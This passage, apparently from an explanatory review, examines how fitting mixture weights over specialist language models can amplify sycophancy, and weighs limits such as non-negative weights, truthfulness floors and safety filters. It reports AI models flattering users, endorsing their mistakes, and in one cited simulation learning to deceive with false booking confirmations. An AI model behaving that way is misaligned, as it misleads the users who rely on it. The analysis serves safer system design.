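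These studies put information about the user into the prompt, but mixture weights add nothing to the prompt. A vector of 20 weights can't encode that the user believes a particular falsehood, but it can make the model more agreeable on every subject.

### Do people's choices reward flattery?

The evidence that people choose flattery is weaker than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in pairs from three human preference datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

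But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing answers to their own prompts. A personalised system would get its feedback the same way. Community Alignment recruits annotators from five countries to study their values.

People's first reactions can also differ from their later ones. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations with a multiplier between −1 (cold and formal) and +1 (warm and eager for a relationship). In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions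 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Participants didn't find the warm versions more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health, but they felt sadder when conversations with these versions ended.

Weights fitted to first-session choices would therefore overestimate how much these people like warmth. Participants also liked moderate warmth best, but a positive weight on warmth means that more always counts as better. Giving the model access to a participant's earlier chats didn't change the ratings.

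### What a weight can amplify

Freezing the library limits what a system can learn from feedback. With log-linear mixing of whole responses, if no specialist changes the odds of a false booking confirmation relative to an honest one, no choice of weights can change those odds either. Fitting the weights therefore can't produce a new way to deceive, whereas the model in the simulations by Williams and colleagues did learn one.

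However, a library may contain flattery even if none of its specialists is named for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 positive values, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. A small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when trained on rules that emphasised these values, compared with 36.9% when the rules emphasised their opposites. The gap for supportiveness was 6 percentage points. They also cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

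Suppose a reference model gives a flattering answer 20% of the time and a frank one 80%. A warmth specialist gives the flattering answer 50% of the time and a truthfulness specialist gives it 5%. Log-linear mixing then produces these results:

| Weight on warmth | Weight on truthfulness | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% |
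| 2 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 29% |

With a weight of −1 on truthfulness, the mixture flatters far more often than any model in the library.

A user can end up with such weights without wanting falsehoods. If the warmer answer in every pair is less truthful by as much as it is warmer, each choice of the warmer answer has Δ = (1, −1). Logistic regression with a squared penalty then gives the two weights equal size and opposite signs, even if the user cares only about warmth. Showing the user pairs in which the warmer answer is also more truthful would separate the two weights, and PReF's rule for choosing questions would favour such pairs.

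The penalty for negative weights in Spectral Souping's performance theorem concerns the user's own reward, so it doesn't protect a user who chooses flattering answers. The library tests described earlier mostly compared how much users liked the answers, so they don't show how often fitted weights work against truthfulness.

### Limits on the weights

A developer could forbid negative weights, either for all specialists or only for those in truthfulness and safety, and the fit would stay convex. Under the mixing formula, the log-odds between two answers are linear in the weights. If all weights must be non-negative and sum to one, the log-odds are therefore highest when all the weight is on one specialist, so no mixture can favour a flattering answer over a frank one more strongly than the worst single specialist does. The developer could then test the K specialists instead of every possible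 mixture, though this guarantee doesn't extend to token-by-token mixing or parameter merging.

Under this limit, opposite tastes need separate specialists, as they do with LoRe's base rewards. All the weight can also still go to warmth, which makes 50% of answers flattering in the example. LoRe and BPM already use the limit, but not as a safety measure. Simulated users mostly preferred an estimator with negative weights to BPM, but the two differ in other ways, so it is unknown how much of that preference is due to the limit.

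Setting a minimum weight, or floor, for some specialists is stricter and also keeps the fit convex, but it works only if something limits the other weights. In the table, a truthfulness weight of 0.5 holds flattery to 31% when the warmth weight is 1, but only to 65% when it is 2. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, a truthfulness floor of 0.3 limits warmth to 0.7 and flattery to 29%. The floor applies to every prompt, including requests for jokes and fiction, and each additional floor leaves less room for the user's taste. None of the library studies described earlier tested a floor.

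A third option is to keep safety outside the mixture. *One Adapts to Any* suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe answers, but doesn't test the idea. Such a filter takes extra computation and will block some harmless answers. Williams and colleagues filtered training data rather than answers, and their filter models were better at detecting open encouragement of harm than subtle steering, so a filter on answers would probably miss some flattery too.

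Later training can undo the reference model's safety training, so relying on it isn't enough. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a reward model already tuned for safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its performance on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. The losses occurred after training on two synthetic datasets in which users disagreed strongly, one of them from Personalized Soups. Performance barely changed after training on Reddit summaries, where people agreed more. Fitting K weights leaves the specialists unchanged, but training the specialists could do similar damage before any user arrives.

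### Who should set the limits

One argument against tight limits is that the default model already reflects somebody's taste. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point to a project in which about 20 workers supplied 80% of the feedback. They argue that personalisation could give people more control over the technology and represent values that such small groups leave out. Gârbacea says that imposing majority preferences on everyone is also a form of manipulation. That stretches the word, but a developer who sets a floor does impose a judgement. For example, if the truthfulness specialist also adds caveats to every answer, the floor forces them on people who find them useless.

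The case for shared limits is that a user's choices reflect neither harm to other people nor anything the user can't see. Kirk and colleagues also worry that personalised models will reinforce people's biases and divide societies into groups with little in common. They propose three tiers of rules: fixed restrictions set by national or international authorities, further restrictions or requirements set by the provider, and the user's own preferences within those bounds. In a library of specialist models, the first two tiers could become filters and minimum or maximum weights, and the user's preferences could set the weights within those limits.

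Gârbacea would let users personalise tone and style, which mainly affect the user, but keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. Sycophancy is hard to place because it involves both tone and accuracy. A warm tone is harmless when the user is right, but can amount to endorsing a mistake when the user is wrong. Capping the weight on warmth would reduce harmless warmth along with the endorsement of mistakes. Setting a minimum weight on truthfulness would target the mistakes more directly, if the truthfulness specialist really measures truthfulness.

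After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised users more control, saying that "a single default can't capture every preference". Respect for autonomy supports settings that people choose knowingly more strongly than it supports weights inferred from their clicks. Gârbacea wants users to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, which is easier with 20 labelled weights than with millions of adapter parameters. If a user's choices had raised warmth and lowered truthfulness, the system could show both changes and ask whether the user wanted the drop in truthfulness.
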